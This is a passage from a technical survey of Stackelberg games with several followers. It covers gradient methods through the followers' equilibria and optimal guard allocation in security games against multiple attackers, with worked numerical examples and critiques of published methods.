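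When several followers make integer decisions, their game may also have no equilibrium. The existence theorem requires convex strategy sets, and the set of integers isn't convex. The heads-or-tails game, for example, has no equilibrium if the followers can't randomise. Before optimising, the leader should therefore check that the followers' game has an equilibrium at the decisions she is considering, for instance by showing that it is a potential game.

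## Following the gradient through the followers' equilibrium

The leader can also recompute the followers' equilibrium whenever she needs it, rather than including it in her optimisation problem. She picks a commitment x, finds the equilibrium y*(x), works out how it would shift if she changed x slightly, moves x in the direction that raises her payoff, and repeats. This needs no binary variables or big-M constants, and the largest problem she solves is the followers' game. But it doesn't provide the upper bound that a global solver does, so she doesn't learn how far her final x is from the best one.

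### The slope of the leader's payoff

A change in x affects the leader's payoff directly and through the followers. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{d}{dx}\,u(x, y^*(x)) = \nabla_x u + \Big(\frac{dy^*}{dx}\Big)^{\!\top} \nabla_y u.$$

This total derivative is the hypergradient, and the hard part is dy*/dx. Suppose first that no follower is at one of his limits. Then F(x, y*(x)) = 0, where F again collects the followers' negative marginal payoffs. The equation holds at every nearby x, so its derivative with respect to x is also zero:

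$$\nabla_x F + \nabla_y F\, \frac{dy^*}{dx} = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{dy^*}{dx} = -(\nabla_y F)^{-1}\, \nabla_x F.$$

The implicit function theorem guarantees that this derivative exists if the matrix $\nabla_y F$ is invertible, and strong monotonicity makes it so.

In the market with one leader and two followers from the previous section, a leader output of 20 leads to follower outputs of 33.3 and 3.3. The derivatives there are

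$$\nabla_y F = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \nabla_x F = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \frac{dy^*}{dx} = \begin{pmatrix} -1/3 \\ -1/3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The leader's profit is $(90 - x - y_1 - y_2)\,x$. At $x = 20$, the followers produce 36.7 in total. If their outputs stayed fixed, her profit would rise at a rate of 90 − 40 − 36.7 = 13.3 per unit of extra output, which is the direct effect. But each follower cuts his output by a third of a unit for every unit she adds, and each unit they withdraw raises her profit by 20, so their response adds another 13.3. The slope is therefore about 26.7. A leader who followed only the direct effect would stop where it reaches zero, at an output of 30, which is also her output in simultaneous play.

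A leader with many decision variables can find the same slope without computing dy*/dx in full. She solves $(\nabla_y F)^\top v = \nabla_y u$ for v and then computes $\nabla_x u - (\nabla_x F)^\top v$. This takes one linear system however many variables she controls. In the market, v = (−6.7, −6.7), which again gives 13.3 + 13.3.

### Constraints and kinks

*Coordinating Followers to Reach Better Equilibria* extends the calculation to followers with linear constraints Gy ≤ h and Ay = b by differentiating all their KKT conditions at once. With multipliers λ for the inequalities and ν for the equations, the result is

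$$\begin{pmatrix} \nabla_y F & G^\top & A^\top \\ \mathrm{diag}(\lambda)\, G & \mathrm{diag}(Gy - h) & 0 \\ A & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} dy^*/dx \\ d\lambda/dx \\ d\nu/dx \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -\nabla_x F \\ 0 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The middle block row is the derivative of the complementarity conditions. In the market, the only constraints are $-y_f \le 0$. At x = 45, follower 1 produces 22.5, and follower 2 produces nothing and has a multiplier of 7.5. The middle rows then reduce to $22.5\, d\lambda_1/dx = 0$ and $7.5\, dy_2/dx = 0$, so follower 2's output stays at zero. The first row gives $dy_1/dx = -1/2$. The direct effect of x on the leader's profit is −22.5, and follower 1's cut in output adds 45/2 = 22.5, so the slope is zero and x = 45 is the leader's optimum.

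At x = 30 the system's matrix is singular, because Follower 2's output and his multiplier are both zero there, which leaves a row of zeros. The leader's profit has a kink at this point, where its slope drops from 20 just below 30 to 15 just above. She can ignore this kink because both slopes are positive, so she gains by producing more on either side of it.

If follower 2's unit cost were 30 instead of 40, the kink would move to x = 50 and coincide with the leader's optimum. The slope there jumps from +3.3 to −5 without coming close to zero, so a rule that stops the leader when the slope is small never takes effect. If she changes x by exactly the slope each time, she ends up alternating between 45 and 51.7. If her steps shrink over time, she settles at 50. *BIG Hype* (Grontas, Belgioioso and colleagues, 2023) handles kinks with conservative Jacobians, a generalised derivative that still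 obeys a chain rule. At this kink it contains every slope between −5 and 3.3, including zero, so the point counts as stationary.

### Smoothing the followers' response

In a finite game with pure responses, a follower's behaviour stays constant except where it jumps from one action to another, so its derivative is zero between jumps and gives the leader no useful information. One remedy is to give the follower a small reward for mixing between actions. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026) regularises a single follower's response in this way and proves that the response is then differentiable for every positive weight τ on the reward. It updates the leader's strategy by gradient steps, projecting each result back onto the leader's set of mixed strategies.

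Conitzer's two-by-two game shows what this costs. Let x be the probability that the leader plays D and p the probability that the follower plays R, so that her payoff is 1 − x + 2p. With an entropy reward of weight τ, the follower's response is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(2x-1)/\tau}}.$$

| τ | x at the smoothed optimum | Leader's payoff if the follower best-responds | Starting points that lead to U instead |
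|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.682 | 2.32 | x below 0.318 |
| 0.01 | 0.530 | 2.47 | x below 0.470 |

Less smoothing brings the leader closer to the true value of 2.5, but it also makes her more likely to start at a point from which the gradient doesn't lead there. If she starts at U, her strategy in the simultaneous game, the slope is about −1 and she stays there with a payoff of 1. A small move towards D doesn't help her, because the follower hardly reacts until she gets near an even split between U and D.

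### Equilibria that the followers reach at random

If the followers may reach any of several equilibria, the leader wants to raise her *expected* payoff. Let p(y, x) now be the probability density of the equilibrium they reach. Changing x alters this density as well as her payoff at each equilibrium. *Coordinating Followers to Reach Better Equilibria* describes the change in density with an *equilibrium flow* v(y, x), defined by

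$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x} = -\nabla_y \cdot (p\, v).$$

Physicists use the same equation for a fluid. It requires that the density at a point change only because equilibria move towards the point or away from it, with v as their velocity. The derivative of the expected payoff is

$$\frac{d}{dx} \int u\, p \, dy = \int p\, \nabla_x u \, dy + \int u\, \frac{\partial p}{\partial x} \, dy.$$

Substituting the flow equation into the last integral and integrating by parts turns it into $\int p\, \nabla_y u \cdot v \, dy$, provided that the density vanishes at the edge of the strategy set. So

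$$\frac{d}{dx}\, \mathbb{E}[u] = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_x u + \nabla_y u \cdot v\big].$$

The right-hand side is an average over equilibria, so the leader can estimate the slope by sampling one equilibrium and evaluating the bracket there. This estimate is correct on average, which is enough for stochastic gradient methods.

The leader still has to know v. The paper proves that v equals the dy*/dx from the linear system if the matrix is invertible at the sampled equilibrium and the probability of reaching that equilibrium doesn't change for small changes in x. When there are finitely many separate equilibria, this holds because her expected payoff is a weighted average of her payoffs at those equilibria, with fixed weights, so its slope is the same weighted average of the individual slopes.

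If the condition on the probabilities fails at even one point, following the gradient can lead the leader to a worse commitment. In the game with tables I and II, suppose the followers play (T, R) while it is the only equilibrium and toss a coin between (T, R) and (B, L) once r reaches ½. The conditions then hold at every r except ½. The slope is 5 below ½, and above it the sampled slopes are 5 or 0, averaging 2.5. The leader therefore keeps raising r until it reaches 1, where she expects 5.5, although she could expect almost 7.5 with r just below ½. The sampled slopes don't include the drop from 7.5 to 4.25 at r = ½ because it comes entirely from the change in probabilities.

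When equilibria form a continuum, the matrix is singular and the leader would have to solve the flow equation, which requires the density p or an estimate of it. The paper instead solves a degenerate version of the linear system, hypothesizing that this is a good approximation. Cianchi, Sanjab and Grammatico (2026), in *Induced Stackelberg Equilibrium Seeking via Iterative Tikhonov Regularization*, object that it may be difficult in practice to verify that the followers' responses have the required property.

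### Budgets that depend on what the followers do

A leader who promises subsidies doesn't know what they will cost until the followers act, so she can't check her budget from x alone. Write the constraint as g(x, y) ≤ 0. The augmented Lagrangian method replaces it with a price κ for violations and a quadratic penalty of weight ρ, and minimises

$$-u(x, y^*) + \kappa\,\big(g(x, y^*) + s\big) + \tfrac{\rho}{2}\big(g(x, y^*) + s\big)^2$$

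over x and a slack variable s ≥ 0, which absorbs any unspent budget. After a number of gradient steps the leader adds ρ(g + s) to κ and continues. The published pseudocode subtracts this amount, which would make overspending cheaper after each violation, so the sign must be a misprint.

Suppose a regulator heavily fines the leader if the price exceeds 30. Without the fine, her optimum is x = 45, where the price is 32.5. With a penalty weight of ρ = 10 and a multiplier of κ = 0, the penalized objective has its minimum at x = 48.6, where the price is 30.7. Raising κ to 7.1 moves her to 49.6, and raising it to 9.2 moves her to 49.9. The values converge to x = 50 and κ = 10, so slightly raising the price cap would gain her about 10 per unit of increase. If the equilibrium is random, the quadratic term contains the square of an average, so a single sampled equilibrium gives a biased estimate of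 the slope. Using two independent samples avoids this bias.

*Coordinating Followers to Reach Better Equilibria* tests the whole method on random normal-form games with three followers and ten actions each. The leader wants to maximise the followers' total payoff, excluding subsidies. She can promise each follower a payment for every combination of actions, which gives her 3 · 10³ = 3,000 decision variables. A budget limits the total she pays out. An entropy term makes each follower randomise slightly. The method ran for 5,000 gradient steps with a learning rate of 0.01, updating κ every 100 steps, and took about an hour.

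Over 30 random games, the gradient method achieved a clearly higher total payoff than the alternatives and kept budget violations small. SLSQP, a general-purpose optimiser, made no meaningful progress from the starting point of no subsidies. The commercial solver Knitro, applied to the single-level reformulation, couldn't solve the problem within a day. One reason for the difference is that an optimiser without derivatives has to vary the payments one at a time, which takes about 3,000 extra equilibrium computations for each gradient. In the paper's experiments, solving the linear system took less time than computing one equilibrium. The comparison supports using derivatives when the leader controls thousands of variables, but it has little bearing on games with ten leader actions, where an exact solver can prove that its answer is optimal.

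The paper also states that the followers in this test have a unique equilibrium because the entropy term makes their payoffs concave. But concavity alone doesn't guarantee uniqueness, as the number-matching game in the previous section showed. If two followers each get 4 for choosing the same side and 0 otherwise, the game with the same entropy term has three equilibria, in which both followers choose left with probability 98%, 50% or 2%. Some of the test games may therefore also have had several equilibria, in which case the optimistic reformulation and the gradient method could have been predicting different ones.

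### Followers who compute their own derivatives

For pricing games in which the others affect each follower only through their total, Maljkovic and colleagues let every follower calculate his own derivative and report it to the leader, who then takes a projected gradient step. She sets the step length by the Armijo rule, starting with a large step and shortening it until the actual improvement is at least a set fraction of the improvement predicted from the slope.

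In their charging example, three ride-hailing companies send cars to four stations in Shenzhen. The authority sets a price between 1 and 5 at each station and wants 198, 103, 144 and 87 cars to come. Its cost is half the squared distance from these targets. An earlier grid search over 25,000 price combinations had reached a cost of 13.6, a distance of about five cars from the targets. Starting from prices of 4, 2, 3 and 1, the gradient method brought the cost down to 0.00002. Starting from a price of 3 everywhere, it stopped at a much higher cost. They conclude that a search for the global optimum would need a higher-level method to choose the starting points.

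However, each company's derivative treats the other companies' choices as fixed, although they also react to the new prices. The market belongs to this class of games, with x in the role of the price, and shows the error this causes. If his rival's output stayed the same, each follower would cut his own by half a unit for each unit the leader adds. He actually cuts it by a third of a unit, because he partly offsets the other follower's cut. Treating the rival's output as fixed therefore gives a slope of 33.3 at x = 20 instead of 26.7.

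In the charging example this does little harm. The authority cares only about the total number of cars at each station, and the queuing costs have the same form for all three companies. As long as no company reaches its other limits, the shortcut doubles the true slope but keeps its direction, and the Armijo rule corrects the step length. In other games the shortcut can give the wrong direction. If both followers in the market example had unit costs of 10, the leader's optimum would be 45, but the shortcut's slope would stay positive until x = 90, where her profit is zero.

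Grontas and colleagues share the work among the followers in a way that includes these reactions. For a given x, the followers repeat the step

$$y \leftarrow \Pi\big[\,y - \gamma F(x, y)\,\big],$$

where Π returns each decision to its feasible set. If the game is strongly monotone with constant μ, F is Lipschitz with constant L, and γ is below 2μ/L², every repetition brings y closer to the equilibrium by at least a fixed factor. Differentiating the same step gives an update for dy*/dx, so the followers improve both estimates together, and nobody has to invert a large matrix. In the market μ = 1 and L = 3. With γ = 0.2 and x = 20, each follower's estimated reaction goes from 0 to −0.2, −0.28 and −0.312 on its way to −1/3. The leader stops this inner loop once the estimates are accurate enough and then takes her own step.

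The followers don't have to reveal their payoffs, but the leader has to trust what they report. If follower 2 falsely reported a reaction of zero, the leader would compute a slope of 20 instead of 26.7 and might produce less, which would benefit follower 2. The method suits followers whom the leader can monitor, or software agents that run a prescribed program.

Shared limits, like the pipeline in the previous section, need extra handling. Grontas and colleagues let the leader divide the capacity into individual quotas and optimise the quotas along with x. The quotas also settle which of the many equilibria the followers play, but this approach assumes that the leader can ration capacity. Jo and colleagues keep the limit shared, replace the followers with one artificial follower whose best response is the variational equilibrium, and differentiate that response. They describe this as finding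 an equilibrium in polynomial time, but their gradient steps lead only to a stationary point.

### Avoiding second derivatives

The matrix $\nabla_y F$ contains second derivatives of the followers' payoffs, which can be expensive to compute and store. *Finding a Multiple Follower Stackelberg Equilibrium* proposes a method that uses only first derivatives. It lets the leader nudge the followers away from their equilibrium, at a penalty for what each would lose by it:

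$$P_\omega(x, y) = u(x, y) - \omega \sum_f \big[\,u_f(x, y^*) - u_f(x, y_f, y^*_{-f})\,\big].$$

As the weight ω grows, the y that maximises this expression approaches y*, but the small remaining difference, multiplied by ω, contains information about how the followers respond to x. Each round has four steps:

1. Solve the followers' game at x approximately and call the result z.
2. Use z in place of y* and find the y that maximises $P_\omega$.
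3. Move x in the direction $\nabla_x u(x, y) - \omega \sum_f \big[\nabla_x u_f(x, z) - \nabla_x u_f(x, y_f, z_{-f})\big]$.
4. Increase ω.

Besides strong monotonicity, the paper assumes that all payoffs are smooth with bounded slopes and that each follower's cost is strongly convex jointly in x and his own decision. For n followers, the paper states that the method reaches a point with a slope of at most ε after about $n^2 \varepsilon^{-6-\alpha}$ gradient evaluations, where α can be any positive number. By this bound, reducing ε tenfold takes more than a million times as many evaluations. The leader moves only about $1/\varepsilon^2$ times. Nearly all the evaluations occur in step 1, because the growing weight ω magnifies any error in z.

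The argument has a gap when the followers affect one another. The equilibrium y* inside the penalty also changes with x, and the paper's appendix correctly derives a term for this, but step 3 and a later part of the proof omit it. The term doesn't shrink as ω grows. In the market at x = 20, step 2 gives each follower an output 10/ω below his equilibrium output. Step 3 then gives a slope of 33.3 + 20/ω, which approaches 33.3 as ω grows. Including the missing term, −6.7, would bring this limit to the correct 26.7. The published update therefore makes the same error as holding the other followers fixed. If x² is added to each follower's cost, which doesn't affect his choices, the market satisfies the paper's assumptions for x below 30, so the stated guarantee can't be right in general. It remains plausible for followers who don't interact, because the missing term is then zero.

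A leader with only a few decision variables can avoid second derivatives more simply by solving the followers' game again at a nearby x. Her profit in the market is 666.67 at x = 20 and 669.33 at x = 20.1, so the slope is about 26.6. The same calculation is a quick test of any hypergradient code.

### A leader who does not know the followers' payoffs

The leader can do this last calculation without knowing the followers' payoffs if she can try out commitments and observe her profits. If she produced 19 units in one period and 21 in another, she would earn 639.7 and 693.0, which gives a slope of 26.7. After each change, she has to wait for the followers to reach equilibrium again. If her profits also vary for other reasons, she needs to repeat the trials or space the outputs further apart. Wider spacing can average the slopes on either side of a kink. For example, outputs of 25 and 35 give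 a slope of about 17, between the true values of 20 and 15 on either side of x = 30.

Probing requires that the followers respond consistently. Cianchi and colleagues, whose followers do affect one another, give an example in which they don't. Followers 1 and 2 minimise

$$\tfrac12 (x + \epsilon)\, y_1^2 + y_1 y_2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \tfrac12\, y_2^2 + (x + \epsilon)\, y_1 y_2.$$

Both followers' first-order conditions reduce to $y_2 = -(x + \epsilon)\, y_1$, so there is an equilibrium for every value of $y_1$. The leader minimises $x^2 + x(y_1 + y_2)$ by gradient steps. If the followers' choice of $y_1$ keeps oscillating, $x$ never converges. If they choose $y_1$ by a fixed rule that depends on $x$, but the leader treats $y_1$ as given, $x$ converges to a point that isn't stationary. She reaches her optimum only if she takes into account how the rule depends on $x$.

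Their remedy is for the leader to impose a rule herself by adding a small incentive βφ(y) to the followers' costs, where φ is strongly convex. If the followers' game is monotone, this technique, called Tikhonov regularisation, makes the equilibrium unique for every β > 0. As β shrinks to zero, that equilibrium approaches the original equilibrium with the lowest φ. For example, suppose the two followers from the previous section, who only want to choose the same number between 0 and 1, each lose a further $\beta (y_f - 0.8)^2$. Both then choose 0.8, however small β is. The leader reduces β and adjusts x at the same time, using only the observed responses. Since her objective is generally nonconvex, she again seeks a stationary point.

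Monotonicity is essential here because it makes the set of equilibria convex, so that a slight push can move the followers from one equilibrium to another. (The example with the oscillating $y_1$ is monotone only if x + ε = 1, so it shows what can go wrong but not how to fix it.) In the game with tables I and II, each follower would lose ½ by leaving (B, L) at r = 1, so a vanishing incentive can't make either of them leave. The leader would have to promise one of them more than ½.

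Other recent work on learning mostly leaves out the game among the followers. In *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025), each follower has a private type and responds only to the leader's current strategy. After every round, the leader sees either the followers' types or only their actions. She aims to minimize her regret, the total payoff she loses compared with always playing the best commitment.

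*Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (2026) shows that even one follower can make learning very slow. The proof divides a triangle of commitments into about $2^{2B}$ small triangles, where B sets how fine the division is. The leader gets a payoff of 1 in one of them, and she learns nothing about where it is from commitments outside it. By trying a corner point, she can test at most the six triangles that meet there. For B = 10 there are about a million triangles, so she may need some 175,000 rounds. A gradient would not help, because her payoff is flat almost everywhere. Bounds like this describe the worst case, and a leader whose payoff changes gradually with x, as in the market, can learn much faster.

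*Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* also assumes that followers are myopic: they maximise their payoff in the current round without considering what the leader will learn from their choices. This is reasonable for thousands of small customers, but a large rival has more to gain from misleading the leader. If both followers in the market kept their outputs unchanged whenever the leader probed, she would measure only the direct effect and settle at an output of 30. Follower 1 would then earn 900 instead of the 506 he gets at her true optimum.

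## Allocating guards against several attackers

In a security game, the leader is a defender who has fewer guards than targets. The followers are attackers who know how often each target has a guard before choosing where to strike. How the defender should divide the guards depends heavily on what "several attackers" means.

### Targets, guards and coverage

The defender's pure strategies are assignments of guards to targets, and x is a probability distribution over these assignments. The coverage $c_t$ of target t is the total probability of the assignments that place a guard there. If an attacker strikes t, the defender gets $D_t^c$ if the target is covered and $D_t^u$ if it isn't, and the attacker gets $A_t^c$ or $A_t^u$. Their expected payoffs are

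$$c_t D_t^c + (1 - c_t) D_t^u \qquad \text{and} \qquad c_t A_t^c + (1 - c_t) A_t^u.$$

A guard always helps the defender and hurts the attacker, but their payoffs need not be exact opposites. For example, an attacker may value publicity that does the defender little harm.

These payoffs depend on x only through the coverage probabilities. There are about 17 trillion ways to assign ten guards to 100 targets, but only 100 coverage probabilities. If each guard protects one target and can go anywhere, the defender can choose any probabilities that add up to at most the number of guards. For example, two guards can cover three targets with probabilities 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 by protecting targets 1 and 2 with probability 0.2, targets 1 and 3 with probability 0.3, and targets 2 and 3 with probability 0.5. *Complexity of Computing Optimal Stackelberg Strategies in Security Resource Allocation Games*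 (Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr, 2010) uses the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem to find such a mixture of assignments efficiently, even if some guards can protect only certain targets.

The method can fail when a guard covers several targets at once, like an air marshal who flies out on one plane and back on another. In one counterexample, six targets form two groups of three, and each of three guards can cover any two targets in the same group. If the defender uses each of the six possible pairs half the time, every target appears to have coverage 1. But three guards can cover at most five targets at once, because it takes two of them to cover a whole group and the third covers only two targets in the other. A linear program that uses only coverage would therefore return a level of protection that no patrol plan can achieve.

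Korzhyk (2013), in *Security Games*, summarises how hard it is to find the best commitment against one attacker, assuming that a guard may also cover only some of the targets on his schedule:

| | One target per guard | Up to two | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable guards | polynomial | polynomial | NP-hard |
| Guards with different abilities | polynomial | NP-hard | NP-hard |

When the guards are interchangeable and each covers two targets, the efficient algorithm works with whole assignments of guards to targets and generates them as needed by solving a matching problem. If each guard covers three targets, even deciding whether the guards can cover every target at once is NP-hard.

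### The solution for one attacker

A single attacker strikes the target with the highest expected payoff for him. To keep that payoff down to E, the defender needs a coverage of

$$c_t = \frac{A_t^u - E}{A_t^u - A_t^c}$$

on every target with $A_t^u > E$, and none on the others. When each guard protects one target, the ORIGAMI algorithm, which Kiekintveld and colleagues published in 2009, lowers E until these coverages use up all the guards or some target needs a coverage of 1.

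Suppose there is one guard and two targets, worth 8 and 6. If the attacker hits an unguarded target, he gains its value and the defender loses the same amount. If the target is guarded, neither gains or loses anything. To hold the attacker's expected gain to E at both targets, the defender must cover them with probabilities 1 − E/8 and 1 − E/6. These add up to 1 when E = 24/7, so she covers target 1 with probability 4/7 and target 2 with probability 3/7. Her expected loss is then about 3.43 whichever target he attacks.

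Against one attacker who strikes one target, the defender doesn't need to know whether he has watched her patrols. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011) prove in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* that her best commitment is also a Nash equilibrium strategy of the simultaneous game. The result assumes that guards are allowed to cover only part of a schedule, which air marshals usually can't do because they must complete their tours.

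### Four meanings of "several attackers"

Papers on security games describe four different situations in similar language. The next table shows each situation for the two targets worth 8 and 6. The defender loses a target's value only once, even if two attackers strike it.

| Situation | What the defender must predict | Best coverage of target 1 | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attacker of unknown type | each type's best response | 4/7 | 3.43 |
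| One attacker who strikes two targets | his best pair of targets | 1 | 6 |
| Two independent attackers | each attacker's best response | just above 4/7 | just above 3.43 |
| Two attackers who share the spoils | a Nash equilibrium between them | just above 8/11 | just above 4.36 |

In the first row, every type values the targets at 8 and 6. In the last two rows, the defender is pessimistic, so she avoids ties that the attackers could break against her.

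**An attacker of unknown type.** Only one attacker will come, but the defender doesn't know what he wants. In *Novel formulations for general and security Stackelberg games*, Casorrán, Fortz and colleagues (2016) assume that she knows the probability of each type, and they solve the problem as a mixed-integer linear program in which binary variables record the target that each type strikes. Each type responds only to her coverage, because the types never attack together.

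In a coordinated attack, such as that of 11 September 2001, a single planner chooses several targets to hit at once, so the defender has to predict his best response to her coverage. With only two targets and two strikes, he always attacks both, and she can do no better than guard the more valuable one.

Independent attackers each have their own payoffs and ignore one another. If the defender's losses from different attackers add up, her problem is equivalent to the one described earlier, with one attacker of unknown type. For example, the best coverage against two gangs that will both attack is also the best coverage if only one will attack and each is equally likely to be the one. The equivalence fails if the defender can lose a target only once, because her payoff then depends on the combination of targets attacked. Even then, each attacker only plays a best response to her coverage.

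**Attackers who affect one another.** An attacker's payoff, and therefore his best response, depends on where the others strike. This is the only one of the four situations in which the defender has to predict a Nash equilibrium among followers. A modeller can recognise it by asking whether an attacker would ever change his target after learning where another attacker was going.

### Two attackers who share the spoils

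In the last row of the table, two attackers who strike the same target split what they take. Let c be the coverage of target 1, so that target 2 has coverage 1 − c. The expected spoils are 8(1 − c) at target 1 and 6c at target 2, and an attacker gets half if the other strikes the same place. The pure equilibria are as follows:

| Coverage of target 1 | The attackers strike | Defender's expected loss |
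|---|---|---|
| below 2/5 | both target 1 | 8(1 − c) |
| 2/5 to 8/11 | one target each | 8(1 − c) + 6c = 8 − 2c |
| above 8/11 | both target 2 | 6c |

If the defender plans for one attacker and chooses c = 4/7, each target is worth 3.43 to a lone attacker. An attacker who joined the other at the same target would get only 1.71, so they attack different targets and the defender loses 6.86, twice what she expected. Adjusting c slightly doesn't help, because neither attacker is close to switching.

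She does better by making the attackers crowd together. Both choose target 2 if half of its spoils exceeds all of target 1's:

$$\tfrac12 \cdot 6c > 8(1 - c), \qquad \text{or} \qquad c > \tfrac{8}{11}.$$

When c is just above 8/11, the defender loses slightly more than 48/11, or about 4.36. At exactly c = 8/11, the attackers may both strike target 2, but they may also strike one target each, in which case she loses 6.55. An optimistic defender can therefore attain a loss of 4.36, while a pessimistic one can only approach it.

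Between 2/5 and 8/11 there is also a mixed equilibrium, in which the defender loses

$$\frac{72\,c\,(1 - c)}{4 - c}.$$

At c = 4/7, each attacker chooses between two options with equal probability, and the leader loses 5.14. Her loss when the attackers mix never falls below 4.36 in this range of c, so allowing them to mix changes neither her optimistic nor her pessimistic value.

In practice she needs some margin, because she may misjudge how much the attackers value target 1. With c = 0.73 she loses 4.38, but each attacker gets 2.19 by sharing target 2 and would get only slightly less, 2.16, by switching to target 1. If they valued target 1 at 8.2, they would attack separate targets and she would lose 6.54. With c = 0.75 she loses 4.50, and both attackers prefer target 2 as long as they value target 1 below 9.

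In larger games of this kind, coverage can still replace the list of assignments if each guard protects one target. For each pair of attacked targets, the defender's payoff and the conditions that keep the attackers from switching are linear in the coverage, so an optimistic defender can solve one linear program per pair. With 100 targets and two identical attackers, there are 5,050 pairs, and each program has 100 coverage variables. If the attackers share equally and value the targets alike, they are playing a congestion game, so a pure equilibrium always exists.

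### What is proved about several strikes

With several strikes available to one attacker, commitment can be worth a great deal. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example with one guard and an attacker who strikes two of three targets:

| | Defender: guarded | Defender: unguarded | Attacker: guarded | Attacker: unguarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Target 1** | 0 | −2 | 5 | 6 |
| **Target 2** | −9 | −10 | 2 | 4 |
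| **Target 3** | 0 | −1 | 1 | 3 |

The attacker always strikes target 1, because even when guarded it is worth more to him than the others. In simultaneous play, the guard stays there, since that saves the defender 2, compared with at most 1 anywhere else. The attacker's other strike hits target 2, and the defender gets −10. If she can commit, she instead guards targets 1 and 2 half the time each. Target 2 is then worth 3 to the attacker, the same as target 3. If he chooses target 3, she gets −1 from each of the two attacked targets, or −2 in total. Guarding target 2 slightly more often makes him strictly prefer target 3.

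The guard at target 2 is useful because it diverts an attack, even though it would hardly reduce the damage if the attack came. But choosing which attacks to divert is a combinatorial problem, and Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr (2011) prove in *Security Games with Multiple Attacker Resources* that the defender's best commitment is NP-hard to compute. Their proof is a reduction from the knapsack problem, which is to find the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit.

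An item of weight w and value v in the knapsack problem becomes a target that gives the attacker w if unguarded and w − 1 if guarded. If he attacks it, the defender loses v whether or not it is guarded. The attacker has one strike for each item, and there are an equal number of worthless targets that he can hit instead. Guarding an item's target with probability w reduces his expected payoff from it to zero, so he will hit a worthless target instead if ties are broken in the defender's favor. With one guard, the defender's coverage probabilities must add up to at most 1, like the weights of items in a knapsack of capacity 1.

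Suppose that the weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 and the values are 5, 5 and 7. Protecting the third target saves the most per unit of coverage, but it leaves only 0.4 units, too little to divert another strike. The defender should protect the first two and save 10 instead of 7.

Korzhyk explains in his thesis that the problem is only weakly NP-hard, so this proof relies on payoffs with many digits. For games in which a guard diverts attacks but doesn't reduce their damage, he reports an algorithm that is fast when the payoffs are whole numbers of moderate size.

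The problem is easier when the defender does not commit to a strategy first. The 2011 paper computes a Nash equilibrium by starting with no guards and gradually adding coverage, while adjusting the attacker's strategy to keep the two in equilibrium. The running time grows with the square of the number of targets. Any equilibrium strategy of the defender forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the attacker, so neither has to guess which equilibrium the other is playing. *Additive Security Games* (Clanin and Bhattacharya, 2022) sorts these equilibria into seven types and gives explicit formulas for each. Its algorithm is meant to be easier to understand, but the running time grows with the cube of the number of targets.

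In these Nash equilibria, the defender and one attacker move simultaneously. The results therefore don't show that an equilibrium among several followers is easy to find, or that the leader's commitment is easy to optimise when the followers play such an equilibrium.

The number of strikes an attacker can make matters to a defender who is unsure whether he can observe her. Korzhyk and colleagues simulated games with ten targets, using 1,000 random games per setting. When the attacker had one strike and each guard protected one target, the computed commitment was always a Nash strategy. When guards had longer schedules, each covering several targets, the commitment failed to be a Nash strategy in fewer than 6% of games. It failed far more often when the attacker had two or three strikes, so the defender may then have to choose between a strategy for an attacker who has watched her and a strategy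 for one who hasn't.

### Uncoordinated gangs in polymatrix form

De Nittis and colleagues model independent attackers with polymatrix games, in which the defender's payoffs may depend on which attacker strikes, or only on which target it strikes. Their example with two gangs and an airport, a bank and a church rewards the guard for arrests but doesn't penalise her for successful crimes, so her best plan attracts both gangs to the airport. These payoffs suit a police unit that wants arrests, but an agency that wants to prevent damage would have to penalise successful attacks.

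A general polymatrix game can also include some effects between attackers. For example, it can represent an attack that puts the whole city on alert and so lowers every other gang's payoff by a fixed amount. It can't represent the shared spoils exactly, because polymatrix payoffs only add separate two-player effects, and here the effect of one attacker on another depends on the defender's action. At target 1, a second attacker lowers the first attacker's payoff by 4 if the guard is elsewhere, but doesn't change it if the guard is there. This example needs the normal form or the linear programs over coverage.

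### Attackers who collude

Two attackers who can make binding agreements act like one attacker with two strikes. In the game with shared spoils, they would always take both targets and divide the total. At c = 0.73 the defender would then lose 6.54 instead of 4.38. If she always guards target 1, she loses 6 whether or not they collude. If she knows only the probability that they collude, she should always guard target 1 when that probability is above 3/4 and otherwise keep c just above 8/11.

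The defender may also be able to make collusion unattractive. *Toward Addressing Collusion among Human Adversaries in Security Games* (Gholami, Wilder and colleagues, 2016) proposes using the attackers' self-interest to do this. In the example, when c is above 8/11, colluding raises the attackers' combined spoils by 8(1 − c), the amount they would otherwise leave at target 1. If arranging the collusion reduces their combined payoff by 1, they gain nothing from it at c = 0.875, where the defender loses 5.25. The size of the gain from colluding therefore limits how much effort she has to spend on preventing it.

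The same group's *SPECTRE* (Gholami, Wilder and colleagues, 2016) plans patrols against two groups of adversaries who may collude. In *Coalitional Security Games*, the attackers belong to a network and can form a coalition only if links connect its members. The defender instead pays to delete links before the attackers form coalitions. This suits an intelligence service that can disrupt communication, but choosing which links to delete is a different decision from choosing where to post guards.

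### Patrols that move between places

Julio Clempner, Alexander Poznyak and their co-authors do compute Nash equilibria among attackers, in models where the players move from place to place. A player's action at one place determines the probabilities of where he will be next. If $s_{ik}$ is the long-run share of time that he spends at place i taking action k, and $\pi(j \mid i, k)$ is the probability that he then moves to j, his time shares must satisfy

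$$\sum_k s_{jk} = \sum_{i,k} \pi(j \mid i, k)\, s_{ik} \qquad \text{for every place } j.$$

The left-hand side is the time the guard spends at j, and the right-hand side is how often he arrives there. These equations are linear, so a strategy for an indefinitely long patrol is a point in a convex set.

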